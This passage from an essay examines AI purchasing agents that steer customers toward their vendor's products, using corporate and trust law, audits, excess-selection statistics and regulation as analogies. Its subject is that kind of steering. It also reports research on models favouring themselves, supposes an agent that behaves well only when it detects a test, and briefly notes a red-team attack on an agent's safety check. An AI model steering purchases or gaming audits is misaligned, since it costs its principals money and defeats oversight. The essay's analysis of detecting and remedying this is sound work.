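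Users rejected plans more often than commands, turning down 39% of those Claude presented for approval. This could be because plans come up less often, or because reviewing one requires the user to think about what she wants. A principal would probably review three offers presented together more carefully than thirty requests to confirm a payment, but the vendor's agent would still choose which three offers she saw.

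### The purchasing officer

A company's purchasing officer has advantages over a consumer. Buying is her job, she may know what hosting usually costs, and she can call a supplier the agent never mentioned. The vendor doesn't pay her and can't retrain her as it can the agent. No study discussed here measures how well such officers check AI agents, so the case for them rests on these advantages.

An approver who chose the agent herself is less independent than she looks, because reporting that it favours its vendor means admitting a mistake. She may also depend on the agent for the file she reviews. UOP's outside directors were in a similar position when they approved Signal's offer of $21 a share without seeing a study that supported paying up to $24. Requiring every file to include at least one quote that the agent did not supply would help.

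An officer can't review every purchase, so firms will set a value below which the agent can buy without approval. How they measure that value matters. If the limit is $5,000 and the vendor's hosting costs $1,200 a month, the purchase needs no approval if the firm counts the monthly price, but it does if the firm counts the yearly total of $14,400.

### A second agent

A program can review every purchase without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, and that rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. This is encouraging for program review in general, but the check looks for destructive or irreversible actions, not bad bargains. The company that makes the agent also makes the check, which is acceptable for catching accidents but not the company's own favouritism.

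The second agent should therefore come from another company, but a different brand name does not guarantee independence. Amazon's shopping assistant runs partly on a Claude model, so a reviewer built on Claude would not be fully separate from it.

Models appear to favour themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight widely used models. In the basic task, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "peace" and "terrible", and had to write one of two model names after each. A model with no preference would match half the words in its own favour. The table gives the average share of words that GPT-4o matched in favour of GPT.

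| What GPT-4o knew about itself | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Used through OpenAI's public website | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| Used through the developer interface, told nothing | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| Told that it was ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Told that it was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference followed the identity the model was given. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when it had no assigned identity and reversed when the researchers gave it a rival's name. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but its preference for itself over GPT shrank to about zero rather than reversing when the researchers told it that it was GPT. Asking the models to be neutral and unbiased did not change Gemini's results, so instructing an AI reviewer to be impartial may do little.

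Matching words is very different from approving a hosting contract, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But Lehr and colleagues also found that the preference extended to the models' companies and chief executives, and affected evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies. The paper cites earlier work in which models rated their own writing and judgments above those of other models. Some of that preference remained after accounting for real differences in quality.

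The finding suggests two precautions for a firm setting up a reviewer. The firm can rent a model through the developer interface and leave the model's name out of the instructions, which worked for GPT-4o. Some models may be able to identify their maker without being told, so the firm should also remove the sellers' names from the offers before the reviewer compares them, listing the vendor's hosting as "service A, $1,200", for example.

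Hiding names makes it harder to check a seller's record of breakdowns and price rises, because that record is attached to its name. A separate program would have to look up the record and pass it on without the name. Hiding names also doesn't remove every bias. A model might favour its maker's cloud only because it has seen more documentation for it, a possibility Catal and colleagues could not rule out, and it could recognise a familiar service from the description.

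A reviewer from a rival company may also have a conflict of interest. If its maker sells the $1,050 hosting, the reviewer has reason to reject both the vendor's service and the cheapest one. The firm needs a reviewer whose maker neither sells hosting nor takes commission on it. Such a reviewer can still share weaknesses with the first agent. All three models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop favoured products in the top row, so two agents reading the same page might agree on a product because of its position. The reviewer should start from the firm's original request and run its own search before it sees the first agent's choice.

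### Auditors under the White House accord

An outside auditor examines the agent rather than each purchase, so its approval is more like a licence than a committee's vote. With enough access, the auditor could read the vendor's hidden instructions and repeat one request thousands of times, which no customer can do. But it could not stop the hosting purchase, and its findings would go out of date when the vendor changed the model.

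Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised to bring in such auditors when they signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 on the safety of their most advanced models. The text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), sets out four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. These layers clearly resemble corporate law's safeguards, and the last borrows its use of independent directors.

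These auditors probably won't examine commercial conflicts. Their task is to assess whether the companies' controls work as intended, and the passage on controls mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into technical systems, but not models that favour their makers' products. However, it introduces these dangers with "areas like" and also requires the controls to monitor "alignment". A company could treat favouritism as an alignment failure and ask its auditor to look for it, but the passage doesn't require this. Amazon, which owns both a shopping agent and the shop, is not one of the six companies.

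The AI labs' promises are voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the labs agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but set no deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also leaves open who may serve as an auditor and what makes one independent. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules. In one of her examples, a firm helps to design a developer's controls and then reports favourably on them. In another, the audit covers so little that customers mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. A vendor could advertise that an independent auditor had examined its shopping agent when the auditor had checked only whether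 the agent could help build a weapon.

The companies have filled some of the gap themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. Anthropic has begun to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

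An audit of steering would need that kind of access. One existing project shows how an auditor could also keep the vendor from preparing for the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's automatic check and told Anthropic how to strengthen it. It then tested the improved version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. An auditor of shopping agents could likewise withhold some of its shopping tasks from the vendor.

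### A vote of users

In corporate law, minority shareholders voting together are a second bargaining party, besides the committee. An agent's users have no such vote, but a consumer association, a buyers' cooperative or an elected panel of business customers could play a similar role. None of the sources discussed here describes one that does.

An independent body representing users couldn't vote on individual purchases, but it could vote on standing rules, such as one that lets the agent choose the vendor's hosting only when no equivalent service costs less. Under agency law, however, each principal must consent for herself, so users who had not agreed to be represented would still have to accept the rule themselves.

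The main strength of an approver that represents the vendor's customers is their number. 50,000 overcharged firms could easily share the cost of an investigation that none of them would pay for alone. They could also threaten to leave together, which a vendor would take more seriously than one cancelled subscription.

A vote can fail, just as a committee can. Pillsbury's *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation* points out that a supermajority of shareholders approved the purchase of Minera. But Grupo México and two other large holders owned over 82% of the shares, so the vote showed little about what the small shareholders wanted. A users' body would similarly have to exclude the vendor's staff and business partners. Its members would also need to know how the agent behaves, which most could learn only from an auditor. Many might not bother to vote, since a household that never buys hosting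 has no reason to care about a rule on it.

### What it costs to review the hosting purchase

The best of the five options for the hosting purchase is to have a second agent approve it, with the purchasing officer deciding whenever the two agents disagree. Except for the hosting prices, the sums below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

When the firm installs its purchasing agent, it limits the agent's payment card so that the agent can't pay a new supplier until the reviewer agrees. The firm's bank has to enforce the limit, because the vendor controls the agent's settings. The firm then rents a model from a company with no stake in hosting and writes the instructions itself. Suppose this takes eight hours of staff time at $60 an hour, or $480.

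Some weeks later the first agent recommends the vendor's service at $1,200. The reviewer, which has received only the firm's original request, runs its own ten-minute search and finds all three services. With the names removed, it ranks the $1,000 service first. The search costs $5 in model fees. Because the agents disagree, the purchasing officer spends twenty minutes on the two reports, which costs another $20.

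She could buy the $1,000 service, which saves $200 a month, so the firm would recover its $505 in the third month. Or she could tell the vendor about the rival offer. The vendor covers its costs at $900, so it has reason to lower its price, and at $950 the firm would save $250 a month. Southern Peru's committee did neither because it kept working on the controller's proposal, and a reviewer that can only approve or block the first agent's choice wouldn't do either.

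Review is less worthwhile for small purchases. Suppose the firm makes 100 in a year and its agent steers 20 of them. The reviewer checks all 100 for $500. It catches the 20 and raises 10 false alarms, and the officer spends $600 of her time on those 30 cases. The review pays for itself only if steering costs the firm more than $55 on each of the 20 purchases. If the officer checked all 100 herself, at twenty minutes each, steering would have to cost more than $100 per steered purchase.

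Waiting half an hour for approval hardly matters when buying hosting, but it may matter for a flight whose price is rising. For cheap or urgent purchases, the firm's own software could pick one in ten at random for the reviewer to check, so that the vendor's agent can't tell which ones will be reviewed.

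## Testing whether the outcome was fair

If a firm reviews one in ten of its agent's purchases before they are made, it can discover a bad bargain among the other nine only afterwards. Corporate law has a similar fallback. When a controlling shareholder hasn't obtained the approvals that would protect a deal, a Delaware court can decide after the deal is done whether it was fair.

A court can err by letting an exploitative deal stand or by condemning one that left everyone better off. Nineteenth-century American courts worried mainly about exploitation and generally let a company cancel any contract with one of its directors, however fair. *The Form and Function of Fairness in Modern Corporate Law* (Korsmo and Myers, 2026) explains that the law abandoned this rule as people came to see some of these deals as good for the company.

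### A range of fair prices

A fair price need not be the best one available. Laster (2024) argues in *The Distinctive Fiduciary Duties That Stockholder Controllers Owe* that entire fairness only forbids a controller from harming the other shareholders, who must end up with at least the substantial equivalent of what they had before. On this account, judges examine the bargaining because genuine bargaining makes an equal exchange more likely.

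Since the 1990s Delaware courts have also accepted any price within a "range of fairness", meaning one a reasonable seller could have accepted. Suppose a judge's best estimate of a share's value is $22, but sensible estimates run from $19 to $25. A controller who pays $20 has paid a fair price, though the same judge might award $22 in an appraisal, where the law requires a single figure. The controller also doesn't have to pay the most it could afford. By this reasoning, Signal did not owe UOP's shareholders $24 merely because it would still have profited at that price.

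Korsmo and Myers trace the range to worries that judges can't value a company precisely and that a stricter test might deter good deals. They don't discuss AI agents, but both worries seem less serious for hosting. Rivals offer an equivalent service at $1,000 and $1,050, so $1,200 would fall outside any sensible range. But a range that suits one large, uncertain deal could still allow thousands of small overcharges. A vendor that charged $1,050 might stay within the range, yet if its agent steered 50,000 firms away from the $1,000 offer, they would together overpay by $2.5 million a month.

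### Tesla buys SolarCity

In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel company that was running short of cash, for about $2.6 billion in Tesla shares. Elon Musk was chairman and largest shareholder of both companies, with about 22% of each, and his cousins had founded SolarCity. Tesla shareholders sued for more than $13 billion, according to *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2023). The other directors settled for $60 million, which insurance paid. Musk went to trial and won, and the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result.

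Tesla had handled the conflict badly. It formed no special committee, and Musk promoted the deal to the board, joined some of its discussions and spoke with Evercore, the bank advising Tesla. He also showed the public a solar roof that did not work. But the board twice declined to pursue the deal when he first raised it, and later refused a bridge loan he wanted to include. Robyn Denholm, a director with no stake in SolarCity, led the negotiations. After Tesla examined SolarCity's finances, the price fell below the range of Tesla's opening offer.

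Writing for the Supreme Court in *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, Valihura (2023) said that a defendant must prove both fair dealing and fair price, and that Musk had proved both. The court acknowledged flaws in the process but found that it was fair on the whole and that the flaws had not "infected" the price. Korsmo and Myers instead present the case as one in which the courts excused a poor process because they liked the price.

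The shareholders made the question of price easier for the trial judge by arguing that SolarCity was insolvent and its shares worthless. Their expert had prepared other valuations but told the judge that he did not endorse them, so the judge had no credible lower figure to consider once he rejected the insolvency claim. One of Evercore's methods produced its more cautious estimates, which ran from $16 to $26 a share, and Tesla had paid $20.35. The Supreme Court found that the trial judge was wrong to rely on SolarCity's share price before the announcement, because investors lacked some important information, but it considered the other evidence sufficient.

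Korsmo and Myers call that other evidence extremely weak. They point out that Tesla's market value fell by about $3 billion when it announced the offer, more than the whole purchase price. That is a good reason to doubt the deal, though investors may also have been reacting to what the offer revealed about how Musk ran Tesla. Korsmo and Myers concede that the all-or-nothing argument made the judge's task harder, so the case seems weaker evidence of lenient courts than they suggest. It does show that a challenger needs a believable alternative price. The hosting firm has one if it can prove that the $1,000 offer existed.

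### From one purchase to four hundred

Proving that the firm overpaid would not establish why. Suppose that models with no stake in hosting choose the vendor's service 41% of the time, perhaps because their training data contains more about it, and that the vendor's own agent chooses it 62% of the time. The vendor's agent is then only about one and a half times as likely as the other models to choose the service. Someone who put the chance of steering at 50% before seeing a single such purchase should raise it only to about 60% afterward.

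Even 20 purchases would not be enough to show whether the agent favors its vendor. If the agent chose the vendor's service in 12 of 20 purchases and a comparison model chose it in 8, the gap would be 20 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about -10 to +50 points, so chance could explain the gap. Few firms buy hosting even 20 times, so a customer looking only at her own purchases can rarely tell whether the agent is biased.

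With enough purchases, an auditor can calculate excess selection, which is the rate at which the agent chooses its vendor's product minus the rate at which comparison models choose it on the same tasks. Catal and colleagues used this score for coding.

Neither Catal and colleagues nor Korsmo and Myers connect this formula with fairness review. But the comparison models are analogous to the arm's-length deal a court looks to, because both indicate what someone without the conflict would have done.

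The figures in this example are hypothetical. An auditor takes 400 real hosting requests from the vendor's records, each with the three offers the agent saw, and gives the requests and offers to comparison models.

| | Vendor's agent | Comparison models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of the vendor's service | 248 | 164 | 84 |
| Share of 400 purchases | 62% | 41% | 21 points |
| Monthly overpayment, against the $1,000 offer | $49,600 | $32,800 | $16,800 |
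| Vendor's monthly profit | $74,400 | $49,200 | $25,200 |

The standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move the gap. Here it is the square root of (0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400) + (0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 400), or about 3.5 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of nearly 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 28 points. That is between 57 and 111 diverted sales, with a best estimate of 84.

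Those 84 sales cost the principals $16,800 a month if they would otherwise have taken the $1,000 offer, or $12,600 if they would have taken the $1,050 one. The vendor earns $25,200 from the same sales.

This interval is valid only if the 400 purchases are independent of one another. Suppose the auditor wrote 40 tasks and ran each one ten times. If a model always gave the same answer to the same task, the auditor would have only 40 separate results for each side, and the same formula would give an interval from just below zero to 42 points. Catal and colleagues accounted for related answers by recalculating their results 10,000 times from random selections of whole prompts or whole agent runs, which kept those answers together.

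They also adjusted for the number of models they had tested. A regulator that tested 100 honest agents the same way but without this adjustment should expect two or three to show a statistically significant bias towards their vendors by chance. Demanding stronger evidence would protect honest vendors but miss more steering, a trade-off courts also face.

### What else could explain the gap

The comparison models may share the agent's bias. Large models learn from much of the same public text, and if that text is full of praise for the vendor's hosting, all of them may choose it too often. The 164 purchases in the example look suspicious because the three services are equivalent and the vendor's costs the most, so a careful buyer would have made none of them. Excess selection measures how much more the vendor's agent favours the vendor than other agents do, so it may understate how far the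 agent departs from what the principal needs.

Catal and colleagues chose comparison models from China, Europe and the United States so that the baseline would not depend on one developer or region. They don't assume that these models are neutral. Commercial ties can also change during a study, as they did when Microsoft and OpenAI amended their partnership during this one.

The services may differ in quality, and the vendor's agent might have information about an improvement to its hosting that other models lack. An auditor could give every model the same current descriptions of the services and then vary the price. If the comparison models stopped choosing the vendor's service at $1,100 but the vendor's agent kept buying it at $1,400, better information would be a less convincing explanation.

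An integrated product may also be worth more to the firm. Suppose the agent can maintain the vendor's hosting by itself, while a rival's hosting would take an employee two hours a month at $60 an hour. Saving $120 in labour would reduce the firm's real loss from $200 to $80 per purchase, or $6,720 a month across 84 purchases. But the vendor should have to prove such a benefit, because it decides how well its agent works with rival services and could make them inconvenient on purpose. Musk similarly defended the SolarCity purchase by citing the value of combining solar panels with Tesla's batteries. The courts gave that argument some weight, but Korsmo and Myers doubt that the hoped-for benefits proved much.

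A vendor could also program its agent to behave well whenever a request looks like a test. The auditor can avoid this problem by using real purchases made before the audit. The auditor could then give the agent the same 400 requests openly as a test, running the version that the customers had used to rule out an update as the cause of any difference. If the agent now chose its vendor's service 45% of the time instead of 62%, the drop would need explaining.

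### The records behind a purchase

Excess selection can show a pattern without showing its cause. To find the cause, a reviewer has to look at how the agent made its choices, which corresponds to the fair dealing half of a court's inquiry. The table adapts the questions from *Weinberger* to the hosting purchase by analogy, since the courts wrote them for mergers.

| Question about a merger | Question about the hosting purchase | Record that would help answer it |
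|---|---|---|
| Who started it, and when? | Did the firm ask for hosting, or did the agent suggest it? | Messages between the firm and the agent, with times |
| How did the parties structure it? | Did the agent choose a contract that is hard to leave? | The terms of every offer |
| How did they negotiate? | Did the agent press its vendor for a discount as hard as it pressed the rivals? | Messages to each seller |
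| What did the decision-makers know? | Did the agent report all the offers it found? | Its search results and its report to the firm |
| How did they approve it? | Could the manager see the alternatives and refuse? | The approval screen and the settings |

The reviewer also needs the system prompt, model version and computation budget from the day of the purchase. An instruction to prefer the vendor's service when options are equal would be strong evidence. Its absence would not clear the vendor, because the preference may come from training, so the vendor's internal tests matter too. If those tests had shown a 21-point excess and the vendor had left the agent unchanged, the vendor could no longer call the bias an accident.

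Records from the time of the purchase deserve more trust than later explanations. In the SolarCity case, the trial judge found the cash-flow valuations that experts prepared for the trial unhelpful, but he relied on Evercore's work from the time of the deal. Similarly, an agent's log is better evidence of why it bought the $1,200 service than a justification the model writes months later.

Principals rarely have such records. Genasci Smith and colleagues want governance systems that can trace an agent's actions across platforms. A useful rule would give principals their own copy of every offer the agent found. Prices change, so if nobody recorded the $1,000 offer, the firm may not be able to prove a year later that it could have paid less.

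A vendor may object that the logs contain trade secrets, rivals' private quotations and other customers' business. Removing customers' names and showing the logs only to a reviewer who has promised confidentiality would be a better response than withholding them from everyone.

### Who should have to prove it

The trial judge in the SolarCity case said he did not need to decide who had the burden of proof because the evidence for Musk was so strong. Valihura concluded that the judge had correctly treated the burden as Musk's, which is the normal rule for the party with the conflict.

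The main reasons for putting the burden on an AI vendor are practical. The vendor has the logs, wrote the instructions and can repeat a task as often as it likes. If a ten-minute search costs $5 in model fees, running 400 requests through each of three comparison models would cost $6,000, much less than one month's overpayment in the example. The hosting firm couldn't run the same test without other customers' requests.

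Making a vendor justify every sale of its own products would go too far. Many of those sales will be sensible, and some customers will complain only because they regret a purchase. It would be better to make a challenger first show either that there was a significant excess of these sales or that the vendor had refused to release the records needed to calculate it. The vendor would then have to prove that quality, integration or something else of value to the principals explained the excess.

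Korsmo and Myers would go further with controlling shareholders by having courts presume that a deal is unfair if the controller could have used independent approval and chose not to. They reason that someone who offers weak evidence when stronger evidence should be available probably knows that the stronger evidence would hurt their case. They would make an exception for a controller who tried to follow the rules and made a minor mistake. The strength of the presumption would depend on how easily the controller could exploit the situation.

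The reasoning applies well to a vendor that withholds its logs or never tests its agent. It applies less well to one that skips independent approval, because a vendor shouldn't have to explain why it didn't use a safeguard that isn't available. A controller planning a merger can set up a committee, but equivalents for an agent's purchases barely exist yet, and review can cost more than a small purchase is worth.

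Korsmo and Myers also think that the other safeguards work only if controllers fear fairness review enough. A controller that expects to win in court has little reason to let a committee bargain. The committee's bargaining position is also weaker, because in a buyout its only alternative to the controller's offer may be a lawsuit. A firm buying hosting has two other sellers to turn to, so it needs the threat of a lawsuit less for bargaining and more to make the vendor mention those sellers.

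### Paying back the loss or the profit

If the vendor fails to justify the gap, it could have to compensate the principals for their loss, $16,800 a month, or surrender its own profit, $25,200 a month. The profit exceeds the loss by $8,400, or $100 on each diverted sale, because hosting costs the vendor $900 to supply and the cheapest rival charges $1,000.

If compensation is the only remedy, the vendor keeps that $8,400 even if someone catches it every time, so steering is profitable. Korsmo and Myers make a similar complaint about controllers. If the worst likely outcome of a lawsuit is topping up the price to what a fair process would have produced, the controller has little reason not to take the unfair deal and see whether anyone sues.

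Delaware courts have said that a disloyal fiduciary should not profit from its conduct, even apart from the harm to the beneficiary. That principle seems better here than letting the vendor keep the extra $100 because it runs its hosting cheaply, at least if the vendor knew about the steering. The vendor could have made that money honestly by offering the service for $1,000, but it never gave its customers the chance to accept or refuse that offer.

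The two remedies differ most when the principal loses nothing. If the vendor matched the rival's price of $1,000 and its agent still diverted 84 sales, compensation would be zero, but the vendor would surrender $8,400 in profit under the other remedy. Korsmo and Myers cite a 2023 case in which the Court of Chancery found that a controller had forced through an unfair deal but that the shareholders had suffered no damages.

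Even having to give up all the profit from the diverted sales would not deter a vendor that expects not to be caught. If one such scheme in four is detected, the penalty would have to be about four times the vendor's gain, or $100,800 for each month of steering, to make the scheme unprofitable on average. Penalties of that size would be harsh on a vendor whose model had picked up an unnoticed bias from its training data, so they should depend on what the vendor knew.

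Courts also have to choose a number from the interval. The range of fairness helps a defendant avoid liability, but it doesn't help reduce the amount owed. Once Delaware judges find a breach of duty, they generally resolve uncertainty about the amount against the wrongdoer. A judge following that approach might use 111 diverted sales instead of 84, which would raise the surrendered profit to $33,300 a month.

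Cancelling the purchases is another possibility. Korsmo and Myers note that undoing the deal is traditionally the preferred remedy for self-dealing, although courts often find it impractical after a merger. A firm can usually leave a hosting service more easily than a court can take a merged company apart. But once the firm's software depends on the vendor's database and translation service, the vendor might also have to pay for the move.

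### Losses too small to sue over

Even if the hosting firm discovered that it was losing $2,400 a year, six hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would use up the whole sum. Shareholders can overcome this problem because one lawsuit can cover the harm to all of them. The SolarCity plaintiffs were pension funds and investment managers suing over billions of dollars.

An agent's customers could try to sue together, but while the auditor can estimate that steering caused about 84 of the 248 sales, it can't tell which ones. Comparison models would have made the other 164 purchases too, so each customer had about a 66% chance of buying the vendor's service anyway. A court that required each customer to prove that steering more likely than not caused their own loss could therefore reject all 248 claims, and the vendor would owe nothing for a practice that cost its customers $16,800 a month.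 Dividing that sum equally would give each customer about $68 a month. Some would receive money they hadn't lost and others would receive too little, but the vendor would pay for the harm it had caused.

The terms of service may add another obstacle by requiring customers to bring their claims one at a time in private arbitration.

Laws written for AI don't yet fill the gap. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that American state laws typically cover automated decisions in listed fields, such as employment, housing and insurance, and that the EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended use. An agent that costs its user more in fees while earning its operator a commission may fall outside both. Colorado passed the first broad state law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

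The FTC may be better placed than any customer to bring a case, because a single case could cover the whole pattern. Genasci Smith and colleagues see a possible precedent in the FTC's actions against "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people online. The agency would still need the vendor's records to find the 400 requests.

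## Forbidding or removing the conflict

Fairness review works only if someone brings a case and obtains the records, which is unlikely when each loss is small and the vendor keeps the logs. English judges faced a similar problem in trust law two centuries ago and responded by forbidding most conflicts outright.

A trustee manages property for a beneficiary and must act solely in the beneficiary's interest (Langbein, 2005, *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*). If the trustee buys a house from the trust, the beneficiary can cancel the sale or claim her profit, even if she paid a fair price, acted honestly and left the trust better off. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule, because the court asks nothing more once it has found the conflict. A controlling shareholder who buys a house from the company could defend the deal by proving that it was fair.

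### Why courts stopped asking

In 1747 Lord Hardwicke, an English judge, worried that a trustee could hide a fraud because he controlled the property. The Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, was badly equipped to uncover one. Witnesses answered questions that lawyers had written in advance, nobody cross-examined them in court, and until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the only judge. Langbein calls the rule "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about a long-running Chancery lawsuit.

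Courts also wanted to remove temptation. A trustee who will lose her profit even on an honest deal has little reason to attempt a dishonest one. Some beneficiaries also can't watch over a trustee because they are children, are not yet born, or have too little at stake to sue.

Langbein thinks these reasons no longer justify the rule. Modern courts can order a trustee to hand over documents and can question her in person, and professional trustees keep detailed records. Beneficiaries find it just as hard to catch a careless trustee as a disloyal one, yet courts let a trustee accused of carelessness defend her decisions.

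The rule can also hurt the people it protects. In an Illinois case from 1955, a landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, who already farmed the land as her tenant, renewed his own lease for a year because good tenants were hard to find at short notice. The court made him give the trust his profit from the crop even though the trust had lost nothing, so a cautious trustee in his position would have left the field empty.

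Langbein would keep the presumption that such a deal is disloyal but let the trustee rebut it by proving that she made the deal prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. Trust law already has such exceptions. For example, a trustee can ask a court to approve a deal in advance, and statutes let a bank acting as trustee deposit the trust's money with itself.

For some agents, the law has moved further away from forbidding conflicts. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for American states, covers people who hold written authority to manage someone else's affairs. Under section 114(d), an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits. A JD Supra commentary that quotes the section treats this as weakening the fiduciary principle.

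### A Monet and a farm

Langbein's answer to concealment is less convincing for an AI agent, because records and cross-examination help only if somebody sues, and few firms would sue over $200 a month. Langbein also explains that corporate law could drop its own ban more safely because a company usually has other directors who can judge the deal, and shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares. An AI agent has no fellow directors, and its principal won't leave over a loss she hasn't noticed.

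But a ban would sometimes cost the principal money. Suppose the hosting vendor cut its price to $950 a month. If the agent could never buy from its own vendor, the firm would pay a rival $1,000 for the same service.

Two of Langbein's examples help show when such a purchase is safe. In the first, a trustee who has to sell the trust's Monet sends it to Sotheby's and bids for it himself. Museums and dealers from around the world also bid, so he can win only by paying more than any of them. In the second, an executor wants to buy a farm from the estate he is administering, so he has little reason to travel around the county looking for other bidders.

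Langbein was writing about trusts, but an AI vendor is usually in a position similar to the executor's, because its agent decides how many sellers to look for. If an unrelated company ran the search and collected the offers, the vendor's own offer would be more like the bid at Sotheby's.

The best rule therefore probably depends on the type of interest. A flat ban suits commissions and sponsorship, because a regulator can find the payments in the vendor's accounts without judging each purchase. Langbein's presumption seems better for the vendor's own products, which may be the best choice for the principal. The vendor would have to show that its agent had searched properly and that the product was worth its price.

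### Flights on the first screen

In the early 1980s, most U.S. travel agents found flights through computer systems owned by airlines. The two largest, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo, listed their owners' flights ahead of more convenient ones from rivals. Travel agents booked most tickets from the first screen, so even an honest travel agent could unknowingly steer passengers toward the airline that owned the system.

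The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, let them keep the systems. But its 1984 rules prohibited the systems from ranking flights by any factor related to an airline's identity and required them to apply the same criteria to every airline.

The rules ended the crudest bias, but an owner could still choose a criterion that looked neutral and favoured its own routes. A large airline benefits, for example, if the system ranks connections on a single airline above connections that involve two airlines. The Department of Transportation, which took over the rules, later required each system to offer a display without that preference. An AI vendor under a similar rule could program its agent to value "having everything on one bill", which would favour the vendor's hosting without naming it.

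By 2004 the American airlines had stopped owning computer reservation systems, and the US Department of Transportation let its rules on the systems expire that year. An independent owner has no flights of its own to favour, whereas a rule about rankings leaves an airline that owns a system with a reason to favour its own. But an independent owner may still accept money from an airline for a better position in the rankings.

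### The European ban on self-preferencing

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act similarly forbids "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the European Commission designates, from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. The first gatekeepers have had to comply since March 2024. The Act's definition of ranking includes virtual assistants and applies even when the user sees only one result, so an assistant that names a single hotel still counts as ranking hotels.

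The ban covers only services the Commission has designated. Its first list, in September 2023, included Amazon's marketplace and Google Search but no virtual assistants. A shopping assistant inside Amazon's marketplace could arguably be covered as part of it. The hosting vendor would be free to favour itself unless it was a gatekeeper. A ban on favouring one's own products is also harder to apply to commissions from unrelated sellers, although the article separately requires fair and transparent conditions for ranking.

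The EU's Digital Markets Act is well suited to small, frequent losses because the European Commission can act without waiting for a customer to sue, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But the Commission still has to establish that favouritism occurred. In March 2025, a year after the obligations took effect, it had reached only a preliminary view that Google Search favoured Google's own services.

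### A million dollars for an alert

Practice Fusion sold software that stored patients' records and showed doctors alerts about treatment. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, drug companies made "sponsorship" payments in return for influence over these alerts. The companies allegedly helped choose the medical guidelines behind an alert and the conditions that triggered it, and sometimes drafted its wording.

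Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain, and the opioid maker's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. Both companies expected the alert to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids. The 2020 settlement also covered allegations about thirteen other alerts, which Practice Fusion did not admit.

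This case closely resembles that of an AI agent with a hidden sponsor. The doctors had professional duties to their patients and the training to question an alert, but they wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design.

The payments were already illegal under the American Anti-Kickback Statute, which makes it a crime to take money for steering business that federal health programmes pay for. The statute did not stop Practice Fusion, but it let prosecutors bring a case without proving that any particular patient had received the wrong drug. A similar ban on commissions would spare a regulator from working out which of an agent's purchases the commission had changed.

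Practice Fusion's criminal fine was $25.4 million, about 25 times what the opioid maker had paid it. A fine that large would make such schemes unprofitable on average even if prosecutors caught only one in 25. Practice Fusion also had to publish documents about its conduct. The agreement allowed sponsored alerts to continue, but the company had to hire an independent organisation to approve each one before doctors saw it.

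### The rule that the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and investment advisers use with their clients. A firm would have to identify any conflict in its use of the technology, decide whether the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors', and eliminate or neutralise it if so, according to NYU's *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts*. Chief Investment Officer's *SEC Proposes New Conflict of Interest Regime for Predictive Technology* notes that a firm could not simply disclose the conflict instead. A trading app that prompted customers to trade more often because it earned money on each trade would have had to change the prompts, even if it clearly explained its business.

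Financial firms and their lawyers objected. Vinson & Elkins' *Algorithmic Allegiances* warned that firms might have to investigate and document their use of any modern technology, and called the rule a major departure from the SEC's usual reliance on disclosure. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group quoted in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens".

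The complaint about breadth has some merit, because a firm would have had to look for conflicts even in harmless tools. The argument for relying on disclosure is weaker, as Schwab's incomplete disclosures to its clients suggest.

Proskauer reports that the SEC withdrew this proposal and thirteen others on 12 June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and that any future rule would require a new proposal. Since the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether firms could have complied at a reasonable cost.

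### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

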